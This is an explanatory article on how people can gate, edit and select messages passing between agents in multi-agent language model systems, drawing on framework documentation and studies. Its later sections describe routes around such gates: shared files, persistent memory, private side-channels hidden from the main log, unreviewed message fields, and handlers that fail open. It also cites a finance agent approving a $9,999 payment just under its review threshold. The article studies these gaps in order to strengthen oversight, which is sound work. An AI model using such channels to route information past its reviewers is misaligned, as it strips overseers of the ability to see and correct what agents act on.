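# Human control of message flow in multi-agent language model systems

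## How agents share a conversation, and what a human gate does to it

In a multi-agent language model system, several language models work on one task by exchanging written messages. Each model, together with its instructions and any tools and memory, is an agent. In many of these systems, the agents read a common record of messages, called the shared conversation, before they write anything new. Human control of message flow means that a person, the reviewer, decides what goes into that record. A message that an agent has written but the others cannot yet read is a candidate message, and the point where it waits for the reviewer's decision is a gate.

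Few experiments have put a human reviewer between agents and measured the result. Most of the evidence comes from related settings, such as those where programs filter agents' messages, or where people review code and approve an agent's use of tools.

In a hypothetical example, a town council wants a report on replacing its diesel buses with electric ones, and three agents prepare it. A researcher searches documents and writes up its findings, a drafter drafts the report from them, and a critic looks for weaknesses in the draft. One council officer reads what each agent writes and decides what enters their shared thread.

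### What an agent reads before it writes

At each turn, a language model receives a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), called its context, and writes a continuation. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model requests a search or a calculation, and the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the context for the next pass. Beyond its context, the model has only what training left in its weights. The drafter can therefore use a recent bus trial only if a person or a program has put text about the trial in its context. This is true even if all three agents run on the same model. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), a study of authorisation in agent teams, points out that shared weights do not give agents a shared context.

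The model also doesn't normally carry anything over from one turn to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for developers who call Claude from their own programs, describes an interface that is stateless by default, so the program sends the full conversation again with every request. (A newer option, in beta, keeps the thread on the server for a short time, so that later requests carry only the new messages.) The "memory" of a conversation is usually a list that a program keeps. A human gate relies on the fact that whoever controls the program can add, leave out or change messages in that list. The developer may even write the messages that appear as the model's own earlier replies.

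Agents in a group read the same message list. Microsoft's *Group Chat* describes a writer, an illustrator and an editor that all read from and post to one thread. Microsoft (2024) gives the example of a user who tells agent A that they like the colour blue. Agent B can use that information too, because both agents are in the same chat. Mistakes can spread in the same way. If agents see the full history, a message from the first step of a twelve-step conversation is input to eleven later turns.

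The orchestrator is the program or agent that decides who acts next and what each agent sees. According to Microsoft, it can pick speakers in a fixed rotation, prompt a model to choose, or follow custom rules. *AutoGen* (2023) describes an early open-source framework into which Wu, Bansal and colleagues built this pattern. AG2 is an offshoot of that framework, and its *GroupChat* sets out the sequence. A manager selects an agent, the agent sends its message to the manager, and the manager broadcasts it to everyone else. A human gate fits just before the broadcast, when no other agent has read the message.

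### A small model of the gate

One step of such a system is easy to write down, and the notation here follows Zhang, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Data Flow Separation*, with small changes. Let H(t) be the shared conversation at step t. The orchestrator picks an agent i and assembles that agent's view of the history, V_i(H(t)). The agent's model f, working from its standing instructions p_i, produces a candidate:

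c(t) = f(p_i, V_i(H(t)))

Without a gate, the orchestrator adds the candidate to the end of the list:

H(t+1) = H(t) + c(t)

*Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (Bo, Hu and Liu, 2026) uses the same rule for discussions in which every agent speaks in every round. The message pool for the next round is the old pool plus all the new outputs. Neither version tests whether an output is true or useful.

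A gate inserts one function, G, between the candidate and the history:

m(t) = G(c(t), H(t))

H(t+1) = H(t) + m(t) if m(t) is a message, and H(t+1) = H(t) if m(t) is nothing

If agents offer several candidates at once, c(t) becomes a set C(t), and G returns one admitted message or nothing. With a human gate, a person decides what G returns, and the rest of the system stays the same. The reviewer doesn't change the agents' weights or standing instructions, and can influence what they say next only through H(t+1).

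Other mechanisms already narrow the view V_i. Bo and colleagues give each agent only the recent part of the pool. *POIROT* (2026), a system in which agents investigate which of them caused a failure, passes an agent only the exchanges in which it was sender or receiver. It also presents messages from peers in the format reserved for a human user, which may well give an admitted message more weight than a message from another agent deserves. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) studies filters on the recipient's side, where each agent has its own rules for what to read and what to retain. These mechanisms all filter separately for each agent, whereas the gate acts earlier, on the record from which the orchestrator assembles the views.

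A blocked message may remain in the context of the agent that wrote it, because an AutoGen agent keeps an internal context of the messages it has sent as well as those it has received. If the agent keeps its copy, the claim is gone for all the other agents but can easily return in the writer's next candidate message. The gate's designer has to decide whether a block also clears the message from the writer's own record.

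### What the reviewer can do

Seven acts cover the decisions a reviewer can take on a message that is waiting.

| Act | Effect in the model | In the bus report |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | m(t) = c(t) | The researcher's summary enters as written |
| Block | m(t) is nothing, and the candidate is finished | A third complaint from the critic about tone goes no further |
| Edit | m(t) = c′, the reviewer's altered version of c(t) | The officer corrects a figure before the drafter reads it |
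| Select | m(t) is one member of C(t) | The drafter offers three openings and one enters |
| Hold | m(t) is nothing for now, and c(t) stays in a queue | A price waits until the officer has rung the depot |
| Send to some | m(t) enters with a list of recipients, and only their views include it | The critic's doubts go to the researcher alone |
| Promote | m(t) comes from a private or side record, outside the shared conversation | A finding from a side exchange between researcher and critic enters the thread |

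A person may have reason to block a message that is true but irrelevant. Anthropic's guide to context engineering reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, and it recommends "the smallest possible set of high-signal tokens". An irrelevant message lengthens the context for every later speaker, which can make their recall less accurate.

A reviewer who can edit messages can delete one sentence and admit the rest. *Mesh Memory Protocol* (2026) describes a scheme that does the same automatically for agents that exchange structured memories. It argues that when only some fields of a message are relevant, rejecting the whole message loses those fields and accepting it lets in the irrelevant ones, so the scheme evaluates each field separately.

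Holding a message creates a timing problem, even though it looks like the mildest of the seven acts. Either the whole conversation stops, or the other agents carry on without the held message. If they carry on, a candidate written in answer to H(t) arrives in, say, H(t+4), where it may reply to a question that the others have already dropped.

A candidate can also contain commands for the orchestrator, such as who should speak next or when to stop. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents' outputs often mix these commands with content for other agents, so they split each output into a typed control part, which only the program uses, and a free-text part. They tested automated rewriting of agents' prompts, with no person reviewing messages. On a task of writing paper reviews, rewriting without this protection left no usable runs. A person who edits or blocks a mixed message could presumably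 break a run in a similar way, by removing a command the program needs.

None of the seven acts changes text that the agents have already read. To undo the effect of that text, someone has to return the run to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agents' states.

### One wrong claim, with and without a gate

Suppose a neighbouring city has published a trial in which electric buses cut fuel costs by 40%. The researcher agent misreads the table and writes that operating costs fell by 40%. The council spends £5 million a year running its buses, including £1 million on fuel, and an electric fleet would cost £8 million more to buy than a diesel one.

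With no gate, the sentence enters the thread. The drafter takes 40% of £5 million and writes that the council would save £2 million a year and recover the extra cost in four years. The critic, which has only these two messages to work from, objects that the four-year figure leaves out the chargers and asks the drafter to move the corrected calculation into the summary. The drafter does so. The error now appears in the thread in four forms, and the later ones need not mention the trial.

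A gate holds the researcher's sentence until the officer has reviewed it. The officer checks the trial, finds that the row in question is for fuel, and changes one word. The drafter now takes 40% of £1 million, which gives a saving of £400,000 a year and a payback time of twenty years. If the officer had blocked the sentence, the drafter would have had no figure to work from. Either way, the result depends on the officer checking the trial. If a reviewer lets the sentence through because it sounds plausible, the result is the same as without a gate.

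According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), claims spread when agents treat one another's outputs as premises, when repetition reinforces a claim, and when systems store unverified claims and use them again. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six common frameworks by putting one plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. They then counted the agents whose output repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding those that explicitly rejected it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error, even though some of those set-ups included agents explicitly assigned to review.

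Xie and colleagues model how a claim spreads using β, the chance that one agent's output leads another agent to adopt the claim in a given round. If an agent reads output from n agents that have already adopted the claim, its chance of adopting it that round is 1 − (1 − β)^n. They fitted β at 0.37 for a network in which all agents talk to each other, so one source gives a 37% chance per round and three give 75%. Each of these messages that a reviewer blocks lowers n by one.

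Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report much more encouraging results in *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, with each agent reading the prompt and all earlier outputs, and tracked individual false or unsupported claims. The next agent corrected 35.2% of these claims, weakened 19.4%, passed on 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse. Factual accuracy still fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three-agent chains, partly because agents also deleted or wrongly changed correct information.

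The two results conflict less than they seem to. Jamshidi and colleagues studied errors on encyclopedic subjects, where the next model can check the claim against its own knowledge. Xie and colleagues planted a notice about a project's private arrangements, which no model could check from memory, and put it in the instructions, which models follow. The bus figure is also impossible to check from memory, since neither the drafter nor the critic has seen the trial. If that reading is correct, a reviewer is most useful for checking claims that rest on a document only one agent has opened.

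Xie and colleagues also built a gate, an automatic one. It splits each message into single claims, checks them, and sends rejected claims back to their author. When the researchers planted errors, the gate's strictest setting kept the final product clean in an average of 94% of runs across the main tests. When they kept the checking but removed the power to block, the share fell to 3.1%, compared with 2.2% with no protection. Because a program judged the claims, these results don't measure how well a person would judge them, but they do suggest that it matters whether messages are held until they have been checked. An officer who watches the thread and flags errors after the agents have read them is more like the checker that couldn't block than the full gate.

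### Approving actions, and joining the conversation

A message gate is different from the approval of tool use, though people often confuse them. In tool-use approval, a person allows or refuses an action an agent proposes, such as running code or sending an email. *Deny Without Disabling* separates the two. In its main example, one agent contributes the digits 12, another contributes 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. Sending the code to whoever asked for it is a proposed action, which an automatic gate authorises or refuses. Someone reviewing message by message could admit both halves without seeing any harm in either, and only a check on the action would catch the problem. The bus error is the reverse case. The officer was right to approve the researcher's request to download the trial, which was an action. The misreading came afterwards, in a message, and someone who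 only approves actions might not see it until an agent asked to send out the finished report.

In the other common arrangement, the person is one more speaker. Microsoft describes group chats "optionally including a human participant", and Wu and colleagues do this with a human-backed agent that can ask a person for input at certain turns. In the model, the person's remark h joins the list: H(t+1) = H(t) + h. An officer who takes part in this way can write that the figure covers fuel only, but the wrong claim stays in the list, and later agents read it along with the correction. If the person gives no reply in AutoGen's two-agent example, the program runs any code in the assistant's message, whereas at a gate, as defined here, a candidate with no decision stays on hold.

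*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the human role in such systems into supplying information, giving feedback or corrections, and taking control. A speaker can do the first two. The paper describes control as overriding, redirecting or halting what agents do. A gate extends that control to what agents read. One person can do all of this in a single run. For example, the officer might approve the download, correct the researcher's summary at the gate, and then post a question to the thread. No one reviews that question unless the developer has also routed the officer's messages through the gate.

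## Where a person can be placed on a message's path

Real agent software has several intervention points, places where a developer can stop the program and ask a person, and the person sees something different at each. The simple model of a gate has only one, a function between a candidate message and the shared conversation. In the bus trial example, the program could stop when the orchestrator picks the researcher to speak, when the researcher writes the summary, when the program delivers it to the other agents, when a later stage of the job starts from it, or when a report built on it goes out to the council.

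Most of the evidence here comes from the documentation of agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build these systems. The documentation shows what a person can do at each point but does not measure how well people do it. Some of the clearest examples come from older packages that are now only maintained. AutoGen's successor is the Agent Framework, which Microsoft (2026) released as version 1.0 in April. AG2 has also replaced its original package, which includes the group chats described below.

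### Choosing who speaks

The earliest place for a person is before the message is written. In AG2's *ManualPattern*, the program prompts the user to choose the next agent at every turn of a group chat. The officer reads the conversation so far and picks the critic or the drafter. In the model's notation, the person chooses only i. The chosen agent's message then goes straight to the other agents.

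Choosing the next speaker gives the officer some control. If the researcher has just posted the doubtful 40% figure, the officer can call on the researcher again and ask for the source before the drafter calculates with it. But the figure is already in the thread by then, because the system broadcasts each message before the officer chooses the next speaker. AG2 recommends manual selection for teaching and for debugging complex workflows, so this method is probably not meant for long jobs.

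In the Agent Framework, a developer can supply a selection function that receives the state of the conversation and returns the name of the next agent to speak. The function could ask a person to choose. In one of Microsoft's examples, the function switches from the researcher to the writer only when the researcher's text contains "i have finished". If a reviewer further along the path cut that phrase as padding, the function would keep selecting the researcher. Another example ends the chat once a designated approver's message contains "approve", so "I can't approve this yet" would also end it.

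### Answering in an agent's place

AutoGen's best-known control for human involvement is a setting on each agent called the human input mode. As AG2 explains, a human component sits in front of the part of the agent that writes automatic replies, and the mode determines when the program consults the person:

- NEVER: the program doesn't ask, and the agent replies by itself.
- TERMINATE, the default: the program asks only when the conversation would otherwise stop, for example after a set number of automatic replies.
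- ALWAYS: the program asks at every incoming message. The person can write the answer, skip and let the model answer, or end the conversation.

AG2 illustrates TERMINATE with a guessing game. One agent holds the number 53 and may give one automatic reply before the program prompts the person to answer. Each answer from the person resets the count of automatic replies, so the model and the person alternate. The model answers "Too low" to a guess of 50, the person answers "It is too high my friend" to 75, and the game continues this way until the other agent reaches 53 on its seventh guess.

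In this arrangement, the person can answer incoming messages as the agent. If they skip, the model writes a reply and the program sends it without showing it to them first. Even ALWAYS is therefore not a gate in the sense used here, because no candidate message waits for the person's decision.

### Intercepting a message before the others read it

AutoGen Core, the lower layer of AutoGen's later versions, comes closer. A developer can register an intervention handler with the runtime, the program that carries messages between agents. Before delivering a message, the runtime passes it to the handler, calling `on_send` for direct messages and `on_publish` for broadcasts. The handler can return the message unchanged, return an altered version for the runtime to deliver instead, or discard the message by returning the special value `DropMessage`.

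The official example, in Microsoft's *User Approval for Tool Execution using Intervention Handler*, has two agents. One works with a language model, and the other, a tool agent, runs Python code inside an isolated container. The user asks for a line of code that prints "Hello, World!". The steps are:

1. The first agent sends the tool agent a message of the type `FunctionCall`, with the tool's name and its arguments.
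2. The runtime hands this message to `on_send`, which checks its type.
3. Because it is a function call, the handler prints the name and arguments and asks the user to type y or n.
4. On any answer except y, the handler raises an error saying that the user denied the execution, and the tool agent never gets the call.
5. On y, the handler returns the message as it was, and the code runs.

This example gates a tool call. Messages of every other type skip the question, including anything the agents write to each other in plain language. But the restriction lies in one line of the handler, the type check, and a developer can change it. Microsoft's *Termination using Intervention Handler* shows the other function at work: there `on_publish` watches the broadcasts for a message announcing that an agent has finished, makes a note of it, and passes it on. A gate for dialogue can combine the two,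 roughly like this:

```python
class DialogueGate(DefaultInterventionHandler):
    async def on_publish(self, message, **details):
        if not isinstance(message, AgentText):
            return message                # signals to the program pass
        print(message.source, "wrote:", message.content)
        answer = input("a = admit, e = edit, b = block: ")
        if answer == "a":
            return message
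        if answer == "e":
            return AgentText(source=message.source,
                             content=input("New text: "))
        return DropMessage
```

`AgentText` stands for whatever message type the agents use for conversation. Other types pass immediately without review, because the program could keep running if a reviewer dropped the message announcing that an agent had finished. An unclear answer blocks the message, much as any answer other than `y` blocks the tool call in Microsoft's example.

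The sketch needs more work before it is a usable gate. It calls Python's `input()`, which halts the whole program while the officer reads. A service with several users would have to queue candidates and collect the answers from a web page. The sketch also covers only broadcasts. A direct message from the researcher to the drafter goes through `on_send`, so the developer has to repeat the check there.

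Other software is more restrictive about what code may do at a given point. In OpenClaw's *Message and delivery hooks*, the hook for incoming messages can take over a message before ordinary processing but can't rewrite its text. Developers use separate hooks on the sending side to change outgoing messages.

#### Typed decisions in Strands

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, formalises the handler's answer. The handler returns one of five typed decisions, and the framework carries it out:

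- *Proceed* lets the operation continue unchanged.
- *Deny* blocks it and gives a reason.
- *Guide* cancels it, or asks for another attempt, and gives the model feedback to work from.
- *Confirm* pauses for a person's approval.
- *Transform* changes the content before the run continues.

Typed decisions help when several handlers examine the same event. With ordinary hooks, each handler alters the event directly, the last change overrides earlier ones, and the framework can't distinguish a refusal from a suggestion to try again. With typed decisions, a denial skips all the remaining handlers, and the framework combines feedback from several *guide* decisions into one message for the model. A fast permission check can therefore run first, and if it denies the event, the slower check doesn't run.

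Proceed, deny and transform correspond to admitting, blocking and editing. Guide, which isn't among the seven acts in the previous section's table, keeps the message out and sends its writer a note on what to fix. Strands doesn't limit how many times the writer can retry, so the developer has to count the retries and switch to a denial after repeated failures.

In Strands, the confirm decision pauses for a person's approval, but it is available only before a tool call. After the model writes a response, a handler can transform the response or ask for another, but it can't deny the response or pause for approval. The typed system therefore seems to support human approval of actions while leaving the agents' text to automatic rules. A developer could probably get around this by letting agents post to the shared conversation only through a tool named, say, `post_message`. Confirm would then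 apply to each post, and the reviewer would see the text as the tool's argument.

Two settings can stop such a gate from working. The first lets a developer supply the answer to a confirm in advance, so the agent never pauses. The second controls what happens when a handler fails. By default, an error stops the run, and with `deny` it counts as a refusal. With `proceed`, according to Strands Agents, a broken handler "silently stops enforcing its policy". On a gate for dialogue, `proceed` would let every message through while the review screen was down.

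#### The Agent Framework's pause after a response

Of the frameworks compared here, the current Microsoft one comes closest to having a ready-made gate on dialogue. A developer adds `with_request_info()` when building the workflow. According to Microsoft, an agent's output then goes to a small component that shows it to a person and waits, instead of going directly to the next agent or the orchestrator. The person can approve the output, which releases it, or send feedback to the agent, which tries again and returns a new version for review.

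This works in pipelines, in group chats, in set-ups where several agents answer the same request at once, and in Magentic, where a manager agent plans the work and assigns it to specialists. The developer can also choose which agents' output needs review. For the bus report, the officer might check only the researcher's output.

The documented responses to a message are approval and feedback. Neither lets the person edit the text directly, so the officer who wants "operating costs" to read "fuel costs" has to ask the researcher for the change and then check that nothing else in the new version is different. A developer could presumably build direct editing with the framework's general hooks, which can transform an agent's behaviour.

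Microsoft describes both tool approval and the pause after a response for Python, but only tool approval for .NET, its other supported language. The sample code for the pause approves every request automatically, so if a developer copies it, no person reviews the responses until the developer replaces that line with a question to someone. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) declares the patterns, which were previously experimental, stable in both languages as of July.

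### Filtering for each recipient

A message that has passed the gate doesn't have to go to everyone. AG2's introduction to its newer package, *Choreography You Can Dial In*, describes an optional audience field on every message. The hub, which is the central program, delivers the message only to the participants listed in that field, or to all participants if the sender leaves it empty. The hub applies this filter to delivery but not to recording, so the log is complete even when some agents never saw a message.

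In AG2's account, the sender fills in the field. To add a human filter, the developer would have the reviewer set or correct the field before delivery. An officer could then send the critic's doubts about the trial to the researcher alone, while the drafter kept working without them. This makes sense if the doubts are likely to be settled quickly, but if the critic is right, the drafter will by then have written several paragraphs based on a bad figure.

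Recipient filters make it harder for the reviewer to know what each agent has read. When all agents read the same list, the officer can predict what the drafter knows by reading the thread. When messages go to different agents, the officer has to keep track of a separate history for each one, unless the screen shows it.

### Reviewing a summary between stages

The person may not have time to read every message. If the work divides into stages, the developer can let the agents work uninterrupted within each stage and have the person review a summary or a finished piece of text between stages.

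Microsoft's Agent Framework lets a developer pause a pipeline between stages for a person's approval. In Microsoft's example, which has a drafter, an editor and a finalizer, the program pauses only after the editor has responded. By default, each agent receives the previous agent's input as well as its response, so the finalizer reads both the approved edit and the drafter's original version, including any error that the editor removed. If the developer sets `chain_only_agent_responses` to true, the finalizer receives only the editor's response. This setting seems clearly better when a person approves work between stages, because the next stage then works from only the approved text.

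A person who reads a summary can't see what its writer left out, as an example in AG2's *Agent Orchestration* illustrates. A finance agent that checks payments is told to approve ordinary ones itself and ask a person about suspicious ones, such as those above $10,000 or with a vague memo. In the printed run, the agent flags payments of $23,000 and $12,000 but approves a third on its own, for $9,999 to "Unicorn LLC" with the memo "Urgent request". The person types "approved" once, which covers both flagged payments. A second agent then produces a table for final review that lists all three payments as "Approved".

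That table doesn't show which payments a person approved and which one, a dollar below the threshold, the model approved on its own. The finance agent's earlier message does, but a reviewer who reads only summaries wouldn't see it. The next version of AG2's example drops the final review for efficiency and ends the run automatically when the table is ready.

### Approving what leaves the system

The last point is the boundary between the agents and everyone else, where the agents send a report, make a payment or delete a file. An officer who finds the wrong saving in the finished report can refuse to send it, but the agents would then have to redo the work, perhaps from a checkpoint.

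Approval at the exit can take far longer than approval within a conversation. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers on its cloud platform, lists minutes as the typical wait when an external tool asks the user for information, and months or years for approval of a whole task. The platform stores the task's state and resumes the task when the answer arrives, so no program stays running throughout the wait. In the guide's expense example, a reminder goes out after four hours, the case goes to a manager after a day, and the request expires after seven days.

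Cloudflare's system runs code that a model has written until the code reaches a call that needs approval, such as opening an issue on GitHub. The system then records the call with its arguments and stops. After approval, it reruns the code from the beginning, taking the results of completed calls from a log so that they aren't repeated, then carries out the approved call and continues.

Waits on that scale would ruin most conversations. AG2's newer package, for instance, closes a one-question consultation if no reply arrives within ten minutes, unless the developer has changed the limit. If a reviewer held the reply at a gate for fifteen minutes, the channel would close before the reply was released.

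| Intervention point | What the reviewer sees | What they can change | Cost in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of speaker | The conversation so far | Who writes next | A short pause each turn, before the model starts |
| Human input mode | A message that has reached an agent | Whether the person or the model answers it | A pause at every incoming message, or only when the run would stop |
| Before broadcast | The full candidate message | Whether it enters, and in some software its wording | One pause per message |
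| Recipient filter | The candidate and the list of agents | Who reads it | None with a fixed rule, otherwise one pause per message |
| Between stages | A summary or a finished piece of text | What the next stage starts from | One pause per boundary, with more to read |
| Exit from the system | A proposed action and its details | Whether it happens | One pause per action, from minutes to months |

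Suppose the bus report takes twelve messages in three stages. A gate before broadcast stops the run twelve times, review between stages stops it twice, and approval at the exit stops it perhaps once. The earlier checks take more of the officer's time, but they catch an error when few or no agents have used it.

### How often designers include a person

Very few public designs include a human approval step, at least on n8n, an open-source platform where people build automations by connecting blocks called nodes. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 public workflow templates that use language models. These templates usually perform tasks such as sorting incoming emails or writing and publishing a post, and don't involve conversations between agents. The study is therefore mainly evidence about human approval before output leaves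 the system, rather than approval of messages between agents.

The researchers treated each workflow as a graph. From every language-model node, they followed the connections for up to six steps, looking for an external action such as sending an email or writing to a database. If any path to an action passed through a human approval step, they labelled the workflow human-gated. If none did, but a path passed through a control node such as a condition or a format-checking parser, they labelled it logic-gated. If the only paths ran directly from model to action, they labelled it automated action.

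| Design | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-gated | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Automated action | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path found from model to external action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| Human-gated | 167 | 2.78% |
| No traceable model node | 372 | 6.20% |

Some of these workflows give a person nothing to approve. But even among the 4,268 in which the model's output can reach an external action, only 3.9% are human-gated.

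The labels can overstate how much control a workflow has. A workflow counts as human-gated if one path requires approval, even if other paths lead to actions that no one reviews. The "logic-gated" label covers nodes that only sort messages into categories, as well as nodes that check them. The count may also miss some human control. One workflow that Tang and colleagues describe writes replies to emails and saves them as drafts in Gmail, so a person still has to press send, but it has no approval node for the method to find. The templates are designs that people chose to publish, many perhaps as demonstrations, so private systems may differ. Templates also can't show whether anyone ever answered an approval request.

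Two of the workflows show how a human gate works. In the first, a language model improves a text submitted through a form and sends the result to a reviewer on Slack or by email. If the reviewer approves the text, it is published. If the reviewer rejects it, it goes down a separate branch, and if the reviewer doesn't reply, it goes to a manager. Many simple gates have no branch for a missing reply, although that may well be the most common outcome when the reviewer has other work.

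In the second, a model extracts the amounts from invoices, and ordinary code repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with existing records. Only ambiguous cases go to a person, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it. This is escalation, and it saves the reviewer a lot of reading. But Tang and colleagues point out that the checks don't establish whether the model read the invoice correctly. An amount that is wrong but correctly formatted, like the 40% in the bus report, could pass every check and never reach the person.

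### Channels that bypass the gate

Two agents in AutoGen Core can communicate outside the framework's messaging system if their tools reach the same folder, because one can save a file and the other can open it. Microsoft's *Message and Communication* describes messages as the only way agents can communicate, but that is true only of the framework's own mechanisms.

The model of the gate needs one more term to cover this. Let E(t) stand for everything outside the shared conversation that agents can read at step t: files, memory stores, shared variables, private channels. An agent's candidate is then

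c(t) = f(p_i, V_i(H(t), E(t)))

The gate G decides what enters H(t). It has no effect on E(t), unless the developer routes those channels through it as well.

In the bus example, suppose the researcher saves its notes to a shared folder before it posts its summary. The officer corrects the summary at the gate to "fuel costs fell by 40%", and the corrected version goes to the thread. The drafter opens the folder for more detail, finds "operating costs fell by 40%", and uses that. The error never appears in the thread, so an officer who sees only the thread can't tell how it got into the draft.

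Memory works in the same way over a longer period. Microsoft's framework can connect agents to stores that keep facts between sessions, so a claim that an agent saved in March can reappear in its context in June, after a reviewer blocked it from the conversation. The orchestrator may be another gap. In the Magentic pattern, the manager agent writes the plan and assigns the tasks, while the pause after a response covers the participating agents. Whether a person also reviews the manager's plan depends on how the developer built the orchestrator.

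Private channels are the hardest to notice. AG2 demonstrates them with three scripted participants, Alice, Bob and Carol, who discuss whether to adopt some new infrastructure. Alice opens a side-channel to Carol and asks whether she trusts the vendor, and Carol says not yet. Back in the main channel, Carol proposes that they request a reference check first. The two channels have separate logs, and a participant who is only in the main one can't discover that the other exists. A reviewer who sees only the main channel would find the proposal sensible but couldn't tell what prompted it. The hub holds both logs, and the script prints them at the end, so an operator with access to the hub can read the private exchange too.

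A developer can close the other channels or gate them too, by removing the shared folder, requiring approval for every write to memory, and forbidding side-channels. Each measure takes away something the agents may need, and each extra gate gives the reviewer more to read. For a short job with three agents, closing everything except the thread is probably practical. Agents that write software have to share files, so for them the gate on dialogue can only be one of several controls.

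A message that passes through the gate may still carry more than the reviewer can read. In AutoGen Core, a message is a data object whose fields the developer defines, and the sketch of a dialogue gate prints only two of them, the source and the content. Any other field, such as an attached table, would go to the agents unseen. A file in a language the reviewer doesn't know, or a 200-page appendix, would also reach the agents without a proper review. Some memory systems store text as lists of numbers for searching, which no person can review. The developer has to show the reviewer the text that the numbers stand for and make sure that the agents receive that same text.

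## Choosing one message from several candidates

A reviewer who sees one candidate at a time has few good options when the message is mediocre. With a gate designed for selection, the agent writes n candidates for the same turn, and the reviewer admits one.

The evidence on this design is indirect and comes from the source code of one agent framework, a writing tool built around a single model, and theorems about programs that choose between a model's outputs. None of it measures how well people choose between agents' messages.

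### CAMEL's critic

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework in which two agents solve a task by talking to each other. An "AI user" gives instructions and an "AI assistant" carries them out. An optional critic chooses among each agent's proposals. The researchers added the critic for tasks where people have clear goals or strong preferences about the solution, which the two agents may not follow on their own.

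In the paper's worked example, a postdoc agent and a PhD student agent write a research proposal about the ethics of large language models, with a professor agent as the critic. The postdoc suggests three ways to begin: discuss the current state of the models, review background research on discrimination first, or ask the student for specific examples. The professor picks the background review because it gives the discussion a structure, and calls the third option too narrow. The student then writes several replies, all responding to the suggestion the professor picked.

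A person can take the professor's place. In CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.societies.role_playing*, the developer sets this up by giving the critic the role name "human". The person then gets a numbered menu that lists the candidates, an option to type their own message, and an option to end the program.

One call to the framework's `step` function produces a message from each agent, so the critic chooses twice. Without its error checks, and with n greater than 1, the function works like this:

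```python
def step(assistant_msg):
    options = user_agent.step(assistant_msg).msgs   # n candidates
    user_msg = critic.reduce_step(options).msg      # the chosen one
    user_agent.record_message(user_msg)

    options = assistant_agent.step(user_msg).msgs   # n candidates
    assistant_msg = critic.reduce_step(options).msg
    assistant_agent.record_message(assistant_msg)
    return assistant_msg, user_msg
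```

The AI user reads the assistant's last message and writes n candidates, and the critic chooses one. The program records it in the AI user's memory and sends it to the assistant, whose reply goes through the same process.

The explicit `record_message` line is there because the agent in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.agents.chat_agent* records a model's message automatically only when the model returns just one. If the model returns several, the agent records none and logs a warning that the developer should record the selected one.

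The rejected candidates therefore enter neither agent's memory, so CAMEL avoids the problem of blocked messages staying in the writer's context and coming back later. If the officer rejects a candidate with the wrong claim about operating costs, the claim does not stay in the researcher's context, although the researcher may misread the table again.

A candidate can affect the conversation in two ways even if the reviewer would not choose it. First, the agent checks all n candidates against its stopping rules before the critic sees any, and `step` ends early if a rule signals a stop. Depending on how the developer wrote the rule, a phrase in a candidate that the reviewer would have rejected can end the conversation. Second, the program takes tool requests only from the first candidate in a response and stores each call and its result in the agent's memory, so a search result stays there whichever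 message the reviewer chooses.

If a person types a replacement message when n is greater than 1, the program records it in the memory of the agent whose message was replaced, and that agent later reads it as its own earlier message. When n is 1, the agent has already recorded its original message but its partner receives the replacement, so the two agents continue from different histories.

#### When a model is the critic

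An AI critic gets all the candidates in one prompt, with an instruction to always choose one. According to CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.agents.critic_agent*, the program takes the first whole number in the critic's reply as its choice, so a reply that began "Of these 3 options, option 2 is best" would select option 3. If the reply has no valid number, the program asks again. After a limited number of retries, two by default according to CAMEL-AI's *CriticAgent*, it picks an option at random. A transcript can therefore contain messages that no person or model preferred.

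The `step` function passes only the chosen option to the two agents, although CAMEL-AI's guide to the critic says that they also receive the critic's reasoning and that it helps them write better responses. The guide reports "some performance gains" from the critic but gives no figures, and it calls self-consistency, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer is used, a strong baseline for many tasks. This is weak evidence that selection improves results, and it concerns AI critics rather than human ones.

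Li and colleagues compare the process to tree search, which explores many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The resemblance is partial, because CAMEL generates several branches at each turn but drops all except one before anyone can see where the others would have led.

### Loom, an earlier tool with one model

An earlier tool, Loom, keeps the continuations that the writer does not choose. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes an early version built for writing fiction with OpenAI's GPT-3. Because the program samples each token at random, the same opening can give a different continuation each time. Loom stores these continuations as branches of a tree, and the writer decides which to extend.

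Five people tested the tool over several months and wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with it. Reynolds and McDonell found that some versions of the interface let a writer produce coherent and interesting passages "through curation alone", without writing any of the text. People drifted into this passive way of working when the tool made branches easy to generate but hard to edit. Five enthusiastic testers of the designers' own tool are weak evidence about writers in general, but they do show that a person can steer a long text just by choosing among candidates.

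Loom also shows that choosing has little effect where the model strongly favors one continuation. At some points in a text, GPT-3 gives a single next token a probability above 99%, and branching there mostly produces incoherent alternatives. The designers therefore tried a rule that branches only where the model spreads its probability over several tokens. In an agent conversation, the officer may similarly ask for four candidates and get nearly the same sentence four times, which leaves nothing to choose between. CAMEL's guide suggests changing the temperature, which sets how random the model's sampling is, to control how much the options differ.

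Loom has one view that shows the whole tree and another that shows a single branch as continuous text. Someone who reads only the single branch can't see how many alternatives the writer passed over.

### How much information a choice carries

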